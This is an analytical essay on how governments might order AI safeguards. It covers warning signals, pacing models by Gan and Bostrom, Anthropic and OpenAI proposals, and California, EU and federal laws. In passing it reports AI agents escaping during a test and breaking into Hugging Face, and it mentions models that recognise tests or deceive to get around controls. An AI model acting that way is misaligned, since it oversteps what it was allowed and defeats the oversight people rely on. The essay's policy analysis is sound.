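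Using several signals helps because each has different weaknesses. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) sets out five criteria for judging a signal: it must be measurable, timely, reliable, convincing to the people who have to act, and connected to the institutions responsible. No single signal is likely to do well on all five. Measurements of an outside cause, such as sea level, tend to give earlier warning, while measurements of the results, such as flood damage, are more convincing.

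The length of tasks that AI models can do is an early signal, but it persuades few people. Many more are persuaded by a late signal such as a break-in at a real company. Haasnoot and colleagues would use a weak signal to start studies and preparations, and a strong one to justify larger steps.

Suppose each of two independent signals detects 80% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe cases. A government that acts on either signal catches 96% of dangers but has false alarms in 19% of safe cases. Waiting for both reduces false alarms to 1% of safe cases but catches only 64% of dangers. A government can do better by starting cheap preparations after either signal and imposing a costly rule only after both, provided the danger leaves enough time between the two steps. A second signal adds little if it fails for the same reason as the first, as can happen when both signals are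 tests that a model can recognise.

The most direct way to stop developers from being the only judges of their own work is to bring in outside judges. Anthropic's new policy does this to a limited extent. In certain circumstances, expert reviewers will see the company's risk reports with few or no redactions and publish a review of its reasoning. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and it said when it announced the policy that its current models didn't yet require a review. Mengesha's proposed panel would be more independent, because its membership would rotate and a public authority would maintain the register of commitments.

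Even an independent panel needs time to decide. If it takes three months, and AI abilities double every four months, the trigger has to be about 1.7 times lower to make up for the delay. The panel also needs a rule for unclear evidence, since Anthropic's experience suggests that many results will be unclear. International health law requires countries to report possible emergencies within a fixed time, before anyone is certain what is happening. An AI law could require the same of developers and bring temporary safeguards into force immediately, leaving the panel to decide whether to lift them.

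## Setting how fast development may go

A licence to build or release a model doesn't determine how soon the next one arrives. A company could pass every test on every model and still release new ones faster than researchers learn to control them, so the pace of development is a separate policy choice.

Delay gives people time to learn about the models they already have and to make the next ones safer. It also postpones the benefits, and a country or company that delays may lose its lead. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes. At that rate, more than 60 million people would die during a one-year delay, though nobody knows how many of them faster AI development would have saved.

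### Danger per month and danger per step

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) separates two kinds of danger, using terms from an earlier book by Bostrom. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a certain capability, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far developers advance, not on how long they take.

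Suppose developers need four steps to get from today's models to far stronger ones. Each step adds 2 percentage points of risk, and each month along the way adds half a point. (Adding small risks like this slightly overstates the total.) If the four steps take 18 months, the risk is 4 × 2 + 18 × 0.5 = 17 points. If they take 36 months, it is 8 + 18 = 26 points. The slower schedule is riskier because the world spends longer with dangerous models and still takes every step. It becomes safer only if people use the extra time to cut both kinds of risk by more than about a third.

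Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, finds the same effect in a larger model. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that slows development by limiting computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A complete pause has a different effect because companies keep acquiring chips during it and then move quickly through the later, more dangerous levels. In his scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, while a pause that starts after about month 13 raises it. But the calculation assumes that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. If fast steps are more dangerous, the rush after a pause could cancel the gain, which is the "dry tinder" problem that Davidson raised about Plan A.

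### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator who wants to set the pace usually knows less about the technology than the company that makes it, and the company may bear only part of any harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the best rule for such a regulator. In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and people learn which it is both by doing, as the company scales it up, and by waiting, as time passes. Learning by doing is risky because the company can't scale the technology back down, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. The regulator doesn't know what the company has found out or how much it cares about the harm.

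The solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator uses only her own evidence to work out how fast she would scale up the technology herself, and forbids the company to go faster. The company may go more slowly without charge. The limit changes as evidence comes in. For example, she might limit an AI agent to a million users this quarter and plan to allow five million the next, but keep the limit at a million if a laboratory reports something alarming.

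In an invented example, full use of a product is worth 10 to society if it is safe and −30 if it is dangerous, and the regulator puts the chance of danger at 20%. Full use is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so she permits it. Society can expect this average if the company knows no more than she does. If the company knows whether the product is dangerous, it will hold back a dangerous one because it would lose from it too, which raises the average to 0.8 × 10 = 8. The company's private knowledge can never lower the average, because the company is keener to expand than society is, and any news bad enough to stop it would also have stopped the regulator. The rule therefore guarantees society an average of at least 2. No other rule can guarantee more, since the company might have no private knowledge.

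The promise can delay safe products. If the regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that the product is dangerous, its average value is −2, so she sets the limit at zero. A company that privately knows its product is safe then has to wait, unless it can prove this to her.

Other rules can offer the same worst-case guarantee, such as one that sets the same limit but also makes it costlier for a company to stay below it. But Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator with such a rule would sooner or later find a replacement that was at least as good in every case and better in some. Here, she could drop the extra cost so that a company with bad news would be more willing to stop early. A company that expected her to switch might change its behaviour to influence the new rule. Of the rules with this guarantee, only the speed limit never gives her this reason to switch, so she can keep to it without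 committing in advance. That is an advantage, given that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when keeping it looked costly. The proof assumes that the regulator's goals stay the same, though, so an election could still undo the rule.

The guarantee holds even when the regulator is ignorant about the company, but she still needs a starting probability that the technology is bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company shares hers. In the example, officials who start at 20% and 30% would set opposite limits, so the rule can't settle the dispute between the camps. The model also has only one company and no foreign rival. In its main version, safety work has no effect, because the technology is good or bad from the start and people can only find out which. Koh and Sanguanmoo sketch an extension in which a bad technology can become good over time, but more slowly if it is already widely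 used. In that extension, a suitably adjusted speed limit keeps both its advantages.

### Promising a risk limit and a deadline together

People who propose pacing AI development tend to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that the delay will be short enough that no rival overtakes. Gan shows that a government can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough.

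In his model, a developer divides its growing computing power among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces the danger from every later model:

danger per month = danger without protection × e^(−S)

The danger halves each time S rises by about 0.69. The scenario begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. Gan allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months, and sets the ceiling at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.

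Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as that ceiling allows, so the developer has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If it puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months and the whole job takes 17.2 months (the rounded figures give slightly less), which fits within the 30 months. If safety research were half as productive, the job would take more than 34 months, and no rule could satisfy both promises. The lowest productivity that could be enough is 17.2 ÷ 30, or about 57% of what Gan assumes.

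Even that is too generous, because a developer that spends everything on safety never builds the final model. Gan therefore works out a policy that allows for both safety research and development. The developer puts all its computing power into safety for a year, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Computing power doubles every six months, so by then the developer has four times as much, and the original schedule needs an eighth of it instead of half. The rest can still go to safety research. Under this policy, the developer keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work.

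| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None |
| A year of safety work, then all spare computing power on safety | 69% of the assumed level | 8% | 13% |
| The same | As assumed | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety work, then part of the spare power on safety | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

Under the policy with the 13% loss, customers would receive no AI services for the first 30 months, and someone else would have to pay the developer's bills during that time. The five-year loss is small only because AI services are worth far more by the end of the five years than at the start. The policy in the last row has a smaller loss but still gives up about half of the services in the first two years. A government can rely on that policy only if it has evidence that safety research is as productive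 as Gan assumes.

A monthly ceiling also limits the total risk less than it seems to. If the three companies stayed exactly at the limit for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The 8% figure is much lower because the danger stays well below the ceiling for most of the period. A government that adopts a monthly limit should also limit the total risk over the whole period.

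None of these figures is a measurement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the 18 months and the 75% "for the sake of example", and includes a guess that a good system of risk limits could lower the 75% to 40%. Gan treated that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculated from it that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. Nobody has observed such a rate. A sceptic who puts the full-speed risk at 10% can use the same formula with the same ceiling and productivity, and would find that the developer needs about six months of all-out safety work instead of 17.

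The assumption most likely to fail is that knowledge gained from early models protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge does not carry over, Gan's policy requires safety research to be more productive than he assumes. A technique that makes today's models honest might have little effect on a model that can recognise and evade it. Research on how well safety methods carry over from weaker models to stronger ones would therefore help a government a good deal in judging which promises it can make.

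### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom measures the cost of delay in years of life, and he counts only people who are alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once would then lengthen the average life if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

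which is true for any risk below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400. If AI added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

That sum compares launching now with never launching. If safety work lowers the risk over time, Bostrom's basic model gives a best delay:

best delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. (If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g).) The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀, or 1/40, and m₁, or 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. It produces these results:

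| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and safety work is fairly slow. If the work is very fast, a short delay is enough. People die during a long delay, and if the work is very slow, the wait barely improves safety.

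The pace of safety work will probably vary. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can study the finished system instead of its weaker predecessors. He assumes very rapid gains for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. Under these assumptions, the best plan for many combinations of risk and progress is to reach the capability quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are available, the length of the pause should depend on their results.

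A late pause looks less attractive if the finished system is dangerous before launch. In Bostrom's models, the danger from AI comes mainly at launch, though he considers the possibility that near-finished systems could make the world more dangerous. At OpenAI, agents escaped during a test of an unreleased model. Gan's scenario includes this kind of danger. In that scenario, a pause with safety research at its usual level does more harm than good from about month 16 of the 18, because the current model is already so risky.

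Gan also tests when a 12-month pause would do the most good if the developer moved its research computing power to safety. On his standard assumptions, pausing at the start is best and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The start is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve. If half of early knowledge is lost, the best date moves by only two months. If both are true, the best date is a little after month 9, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. Bostrom's burst of progress could be larger than a threefold increase, and nobody has measured that either.

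### When Bostrom's conclusion reverses

Bostrom's result depends heavily on his choice to count only living people. At a risk of 20%, his formula makes a short delay worthwhile only if the risk is falling by about 1.9 percentage points a year. Suppose an official also counts nine future people for every living one, values their lives equally, and thinks that a delay would cost them nothing. She would accept the delay if the risk were falling by only about 0.2 points a year. Bostrom leaves the perspective that includes future people for later work, and accepts that extinction becomes a central concern when they count. In an earlier paper, he showed that very long delays could then be worthwhile.

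Better medicine could also reverse the conclusion. If doctors were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% without superintelligence, waiting 50 years would expose people to about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now. Bostrom thinks that long a delay might then make sense. People who believe that a life is complete at about 70, with little to gain from more years, should also prefer a much later launch, though he argues that they are mistaken about what healthy old age would be like.

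Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject Bostrom's starting point and want a worldwide ban, arguing that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, only later and one at a time. That reply is not enough if they are right about the odds, because under his own model the best choice is never to launch when the risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing. Their dispute is therefore partly about how high the risk is and how much safety work can reduce it.

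Other critics compare the launch to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. The comparison is fair for people who are already ill, but a patient can refuse surgery, and nobody could opt out of the launch. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch, while the young and comfortable gain more from waiting. He argues that if a government gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date is probably earlier. A parent who expects her children to live another 70 years could reasonably object that his average hides what they would be risking.

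He doesn't claim that his models justify any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could come so early that people refuse to pause again when it matters, exempt the military and move the work there, or become a permanent ban.

### What developers have proposed and done

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He expects progress to seem fast even then. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators permanent access, like an employee's, to check whether the company does what it claims. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though such an agreement would be legally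 difficult without government help. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can show whether a company keeps its promises, but they don't slow development. The limits on progress would slow it, but they depend on an agreement among rivals.

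According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk thinks that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but not the danger from a model inside the company, and it could leave the public and the government less aware of what developers had built.

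OpenAI had already gone further in August, when it suspended training of its latest models for two weeks. At Gan's assumed rate, two weeks of ordinary safety research would remove about 4% of later danger, or about 8% if the company moved its research computing power to safety work. A pause that short is more useful if it lets a company fix a known fault, such as the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in.

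A company that pauses AI development on its own chooses when the pause starts and ends. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single lab, company or interest group. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic had taken towards them voluntarily. He argues that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and so rejects the idea that building it is a roll of the dice with fixed odds.

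The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careless developers can make the risk much worse but doubts that careful ones can make it small enough. He also objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading by example while building some of the most advanced models, which he says encourages others to race. Dario Amodei's evidence for the strategy is that rivals took an interest in Anthropic's safety practices after recruits said those practices were why they chose the company. This supports the claim that good practices spread, but Zvi points out that a company in second place could set the same example.

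### Four ways to slow a developer

The AI Futures Project's proposals are more detailed than Amodei's. It would have the American government begin with the simplest and move towards those that are harder to run, choosing only one of the middle two:

| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | Companies can stockpile data for later training |
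| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | It gains most time while models are still weak |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | At most 1% existential risk per company per month | Companies will press the assessors for low estimates |

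Safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart, so a company could label capability research as safety research. The requirement to publish discourages this, because a company that used its safety share to improve capabilities would pay the whole cost while its competitors got the results for free. But publication could make the research less useful, because a company may keep its best methods out of experiments it has to publish. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5% and raise it once the system works.

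It considers the cap on risk the best of the four if a government can run it well, because a company could then keep advancing whenever it had strong evidence of safety. But officials could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company they disliked. A risk of 1% a month is also enormous by ordinary standards. For comparison, the American aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

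The choice also determines whether uncertainty about safety research affects the dates or the risk. The first three options fix how much work goes into capabilities or which models may do it, so the dates are predictable but the risk depends on how productive the safety research is. Under a cap on risk, the length of the delay depends on that productivity instead. In Gan's scenario, the cap requires 12 months of delay at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter.

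Gan compared the options under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum shares lowered the chance of catastrophe under all ten, by 15 to 71 points. The effect of a cap ranged from a fall of 74 points to a rise of 24, and that of the rule about older models from a fall of 36 to a rise of 12. An official who doesn't know which assumption is right therefore has a good reason to prefer minimum shares, even though a cap could lower the risk slightly more. The AI Futures Project might reply that minimum shares slow development too early, when extra time is less valuable. Whether that is true depends on how well early safety knowledge lasts, as it does for Bostrom's late pause.

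The group is confident that strong pacing should begin around when AI fully automates software engineering. Its members' median estimates for that date range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin strong pacing today, but all support a moderate trial now so that companies and officials learn how to pace development. A requirement to devote 5–20% of computing power to published safety research would be useful even if nothing stricter followed.

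### Whether restraint hands the lead to rivals

The usual argument against slowing AI development is that a country that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake America, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against model theft. Those conditions make the plan safer for America, but they also give China less reason to join it.

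The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Much of their progress comes from copying American models and methods, and a halt would leave them with less to copy. For example, a developer six months behind would take 12 months to close the gap if it could advance only half as fast without the leader's work. The United States could speed up again if China came close. The group adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign state, so racing ahead might give China the most dangerous ones almost immediately.

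These replies support a delay of about a year at most. Gan's 12-month deadline comes from the same estimate, and his results are sensitive to it. If China needed only six months to catch up, the 30 months available would fall to 24, and safety research would have to reach at least 72% of the assumed productivity instead of 57%. A country can also use up its lead only once, so a pause this year may leave no room for one later, when models are more dangerous. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement system and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months.

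An agreement between the two countries could provide years of extra time instead of months, but it would require inspections and long negotiations, and one side might cheat.

The strength of the rivalry argument depends on what a minister fears. In Gan's scenario, American restraint cuts the risk of losing control of AI from 75% to 8%. Suppose restraint also gave a Chinese developer a 50% chance of getting ahead and building the same systems at full speed. If that developer also ran a 75% risk, the overall risk would be about 42%, still far below the 75% from racing. Restraint would raise the risk only if the rival were more reckless than the Americans would have been. Even if the rival's risk were 90%, restraint would raise the overall risk only if the rival had a more than 80% chance of getting ahead. A minister whose main fear is loss of control should therefore not reject restraint because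 of rivalry alone. One who fears Chinese control of a working superintelligence almost as much as a catastrophe would need a much safer lead before slowing down.

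## How California, the European Union and Washington ordered their measures

California, the European Union and the American federal government have each had to decide which safeguards to adopt first. California vetoed a strict bill and then passed milder laws one at a time. The EU passed a broad law early and has since moved some of its deadlines. Washington dropped a small reporting rule and in September 2026 accepted voluntary promises from six companies. Judging each sequence involves asking what the government did first, what it learned, whether it used the lesson in later steps, and what drawbacks the order had or options it ruled out.

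### California's veto

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Developers would have needed a way to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A new state board would have overseen them. Wiener argued for acting early, saying "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

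Governor Gavin Newsom agreed with him about that but vetoed the bill anyway. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so the public might feel safer than it was. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing, but wanted any law to rest on evidence about how AI was developing.

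These objections call for different remedies. A law should cover more developers if small models can be dangerous, and fewer uses if basic functions are harmless. Judging each use separately could answer both objections, but it would do little about a model that escaped from its developer's computers before anyone had used it.

### An expert report without a probability

Newsom asked three scholars to lead a working group on what California should do instead. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released the final version in June, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Bengio and Narayanan reviewed the draft, so the group heard from both sides of the dispute about catastrophic risk.

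*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives no probability of disaster. It records that some experts expect societal-scale harm within months while others think it is decades away. It also separates risks by the strength of the evidence. Scams, biased systems and false output have already done harm. The evidence on AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control is incomplete but growing. To produce more evidence on these risks, the report recommends public disclosure, outside testing, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

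The working group also rejected the idea that only harm that has already happened counts as evidence. People can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. From the 1960s to the 1980s, oil companies' researchers modelled global warming, and ExxonMobil's projections later proved 63% to 83% accurate. These examples show that a forecast can be good evidence. But both relied on well-tested physics, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected that AI forecasts have no similar basis.

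The group's example from computing is closer. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. It copied itself out of his control and within a day had compromised 5% to 10% of them. Researchers had warned about weak security years earlier, but by the time the danger was obvious, the internet's basic design was hard to change. The group concluded that the opportunity to set good rules for AI might also close. Its three main historical cases (the internet, tobacco and energy) all involve governments that acted too late or knew too little. A case in which an early rule did lasting damage would have been a better test of the group's conclusion.

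The report took no position on any bill. But people can support its measures for different reasons, and several of them became law three months later.

### SB 53

SB 53, also by Wiener, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes it as a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency. Developers that also earn more than $500 million a year must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

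California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It covers incidents in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carries out a cyberattack or other crime, or evades control. It doesn't set a safety level that models must reach.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law protects employees who work on these risks when they alert the authorities. Most of these measures come close to passing the no-regret test, because they cost large companies little and a later legislature could repeal or strengthen them.

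Wiener had to make major concessions to pass the bill. According to the committee, amendments meant to satisfy opponents removed a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties.

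Another amendment narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Suppose a developer's agents broke into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, but injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage. The developer would have to report this only if, outside a test designed to provoke deception, the model had used deception to get around its controls in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. This definition leaves out many near misses, which a state needs to hear about if it wants to learn before a disaster.

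The law also keeps the feature that Newsom had criticised in SB 1047, a threshold based on computing power, and adds one based on revenue. A startup that exceeded the computing threshold but earned $400 million, below the revenue threshold, would have to publish its model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not a safety framework. The legislature found that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to pass another law (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

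A badly placed threshold does less damage in SB 53 than it would have done in SB 1047, because the duties on either side of it differ less. The threshold can still go out of date. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. In the final version, the Department of Technology recommends updates every year, but only the legislature can adopt them (California Governor's Office, 2025).

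### Auditors before audits

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern outside auditors. SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire one, and AB 1405 does not appear to either.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows a developer to pay its own auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. An auditor that hopes to be rehired will still have a reason to please the developer. A developer's main incentive to hire an auditor is that, if it is sued over harm done by its AI, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case.

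AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to the digest on CalMatters, auditors must register to sell or conduct covered audits after that date, and the public will be able to report misconduct by auditors.

California first tried to require AI audits without rules about who could perform them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) lists many bills that originally included a compulsory audit, on subjects from medical software to companion chatbots. By July 2026, none had become law with the audit still in it. Business groups had objected that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no agreed procedures and nobody to discipline a bad auditor. The committee concluded that the state needed rules about who could audit before it could require audits.

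That answers the objection, but few people will train as AI auditors if no developer has to hire them. In spring 2026 the Illinois legislature chose the opposite order and passed a bill that requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Illinois's auditors would have to follow generally accepted standards, which barely exist for AI, so early audits could vary widely in quality. California's approach should produce better standards, but it may lead to very few audits.

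It will also take a long time. If the length of tasks that AI can do keeps doubling every four months, then by the time California's criteria are due, models will be able to do tasks about 15 times as long as they could when Newsom signed the law. By the deadline for the register, the tasks will be about 120 times as long. A later law that makes audits compulsory would add further delay.

The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* traces SB 813 to a recommendation by the governor's working group. Criticism also changed the bill. The July version would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards, and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that no seven people could know enough about hospitals, banks, transport and everything else that uses AI. The signed law has no commission and instead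 requires the agency to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

But legislators could not use the state's summaries of what SB 53 had revealed. The first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, and the first recommendations on the law's scope, aren't due until 1 January 2027, almost four months after Newsom signed the auditing laws. California has so far learned more from its political fights than from the evidence its disclosure law was meant to provide.

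### The European Union's early start

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people had used a chatbot powered by a large language model. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, banning a few and setting strict duties for high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, the technology that now worries people most. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on such models, in November 2022. The negotiations were long enough for legislators to add rules for these models before the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

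The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers generally have to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must also test and secure them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can update the threshold without a new Act, much as California's attorney general could have done under the earlier draft of SB 53.

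A Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can now demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

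The order makes sense for these models. Developers had a year to work with the duties and the Code before they could be fined, and officials had a year to find out which parts were unclear. The drawback was that a developer could ignore the duties during that year without a penalty from the Commission.

### Was the Omnibus delay a useful correction?

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, with another year for AI inside products such as medical devices and lifts. But the European standards bodies were late in writing the detailed technical standards that companies needed in order to know what the duties meant in practice.

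In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the duties once the standards and other support were ready, and by fixed dates at the latest. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amending law, known as the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products, 2 August 2028. These are the fixed dates the Commission had proposed.

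One way to tell adaptation from a premature rule is to ask whether the change responded to new evidence about risk. This delay happened mainly because the preparations weren't finished, not because studies had shown hiring software to be less harmful than legislators believed in 2024. Legislators had underestimated the lead time, as the planners of London's flood defences did, and had set a date before knowing whether anyone could meet it. The date was premature, but that doesn't show that the duties were a mistake. Once the standards were late, a delay was probably better than making companies guess what the law required.

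The postponement became law six days before the original deadline, so a company that had prepared on time had spent its money earlier than it needed to, while a competitor that had bet on a delay had saved some. Companies may make the same bet about the new deadline, December 2027. People whom faulty software wrongly turns down for a job must also wait another 16 months for the Act's protection.

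The EU's delay is weak evidence against early rules for catastrophic risk, because the main duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. It is better evidence that broad laws are hard to implement. A law that covers lifts, loans and job applications needs standards for all of them, and the EU had trouble producing so many at once, while the narrower rules for general-purpose models needed only one code.

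### Washington's preference for voluntary action

The federal government started with a much smaller step, the reporting rule that Biden's administration proposed and Trump's abandoned. In 2025 the Senate refused to stop the states from passing their own AI laws, so California could go ahead. Congress has also produced drafts, including one that a Republican and a Democrat in the House released in June 2026, which would require large developers to undergo outside audits twice a year.

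The president preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026 he ordered a system under which companies could let the government examine frontier models before release, apparently because of cybersecurity worries, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

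The one-page accord has four layers. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, let an outside auditor or evaluator check it too, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. The companies also promise that their models won't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which looks like a response to the break-in at Hugging Face.

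The administration has a case for this approach. The accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), makes every company responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that earns the public's trust. The White House attributes American leadership in AI to a culture of innovation, and Trump believes that the country must not lose the AI race. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The accord also leaves room for legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops. Companies could try out audits first, and Congress could then write the methods that worked into law, instead of guessing as the EU did with its high-risk deadlines.

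On paper, the accord goes further than California, because all six companies have promised an outside assessment, which California's legislature has repeatedly failed to require. They made that promise within weeks, while California's auditing standards will take more than a year.

The accord's weakness is enforcement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. It also sets no threshold that would stop a release and no penalty for breaking a commitment. A company could choose a lenient auditor, receive a bad report and release the model anyway, risking only embarrassment if outsiders found out.

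A government that prefers to wait especially needs evidence, because waiting makes sense only if researchers are likely to find a real danger in time. The abandoned reporting rule would have given the government more information without restricting what anyone could build, so dropping it is hard to justify even on the administration's own reasoning, except on legal grounds. The voluntary examinations may provide some of that information, as long as companies keep agreeing to them.

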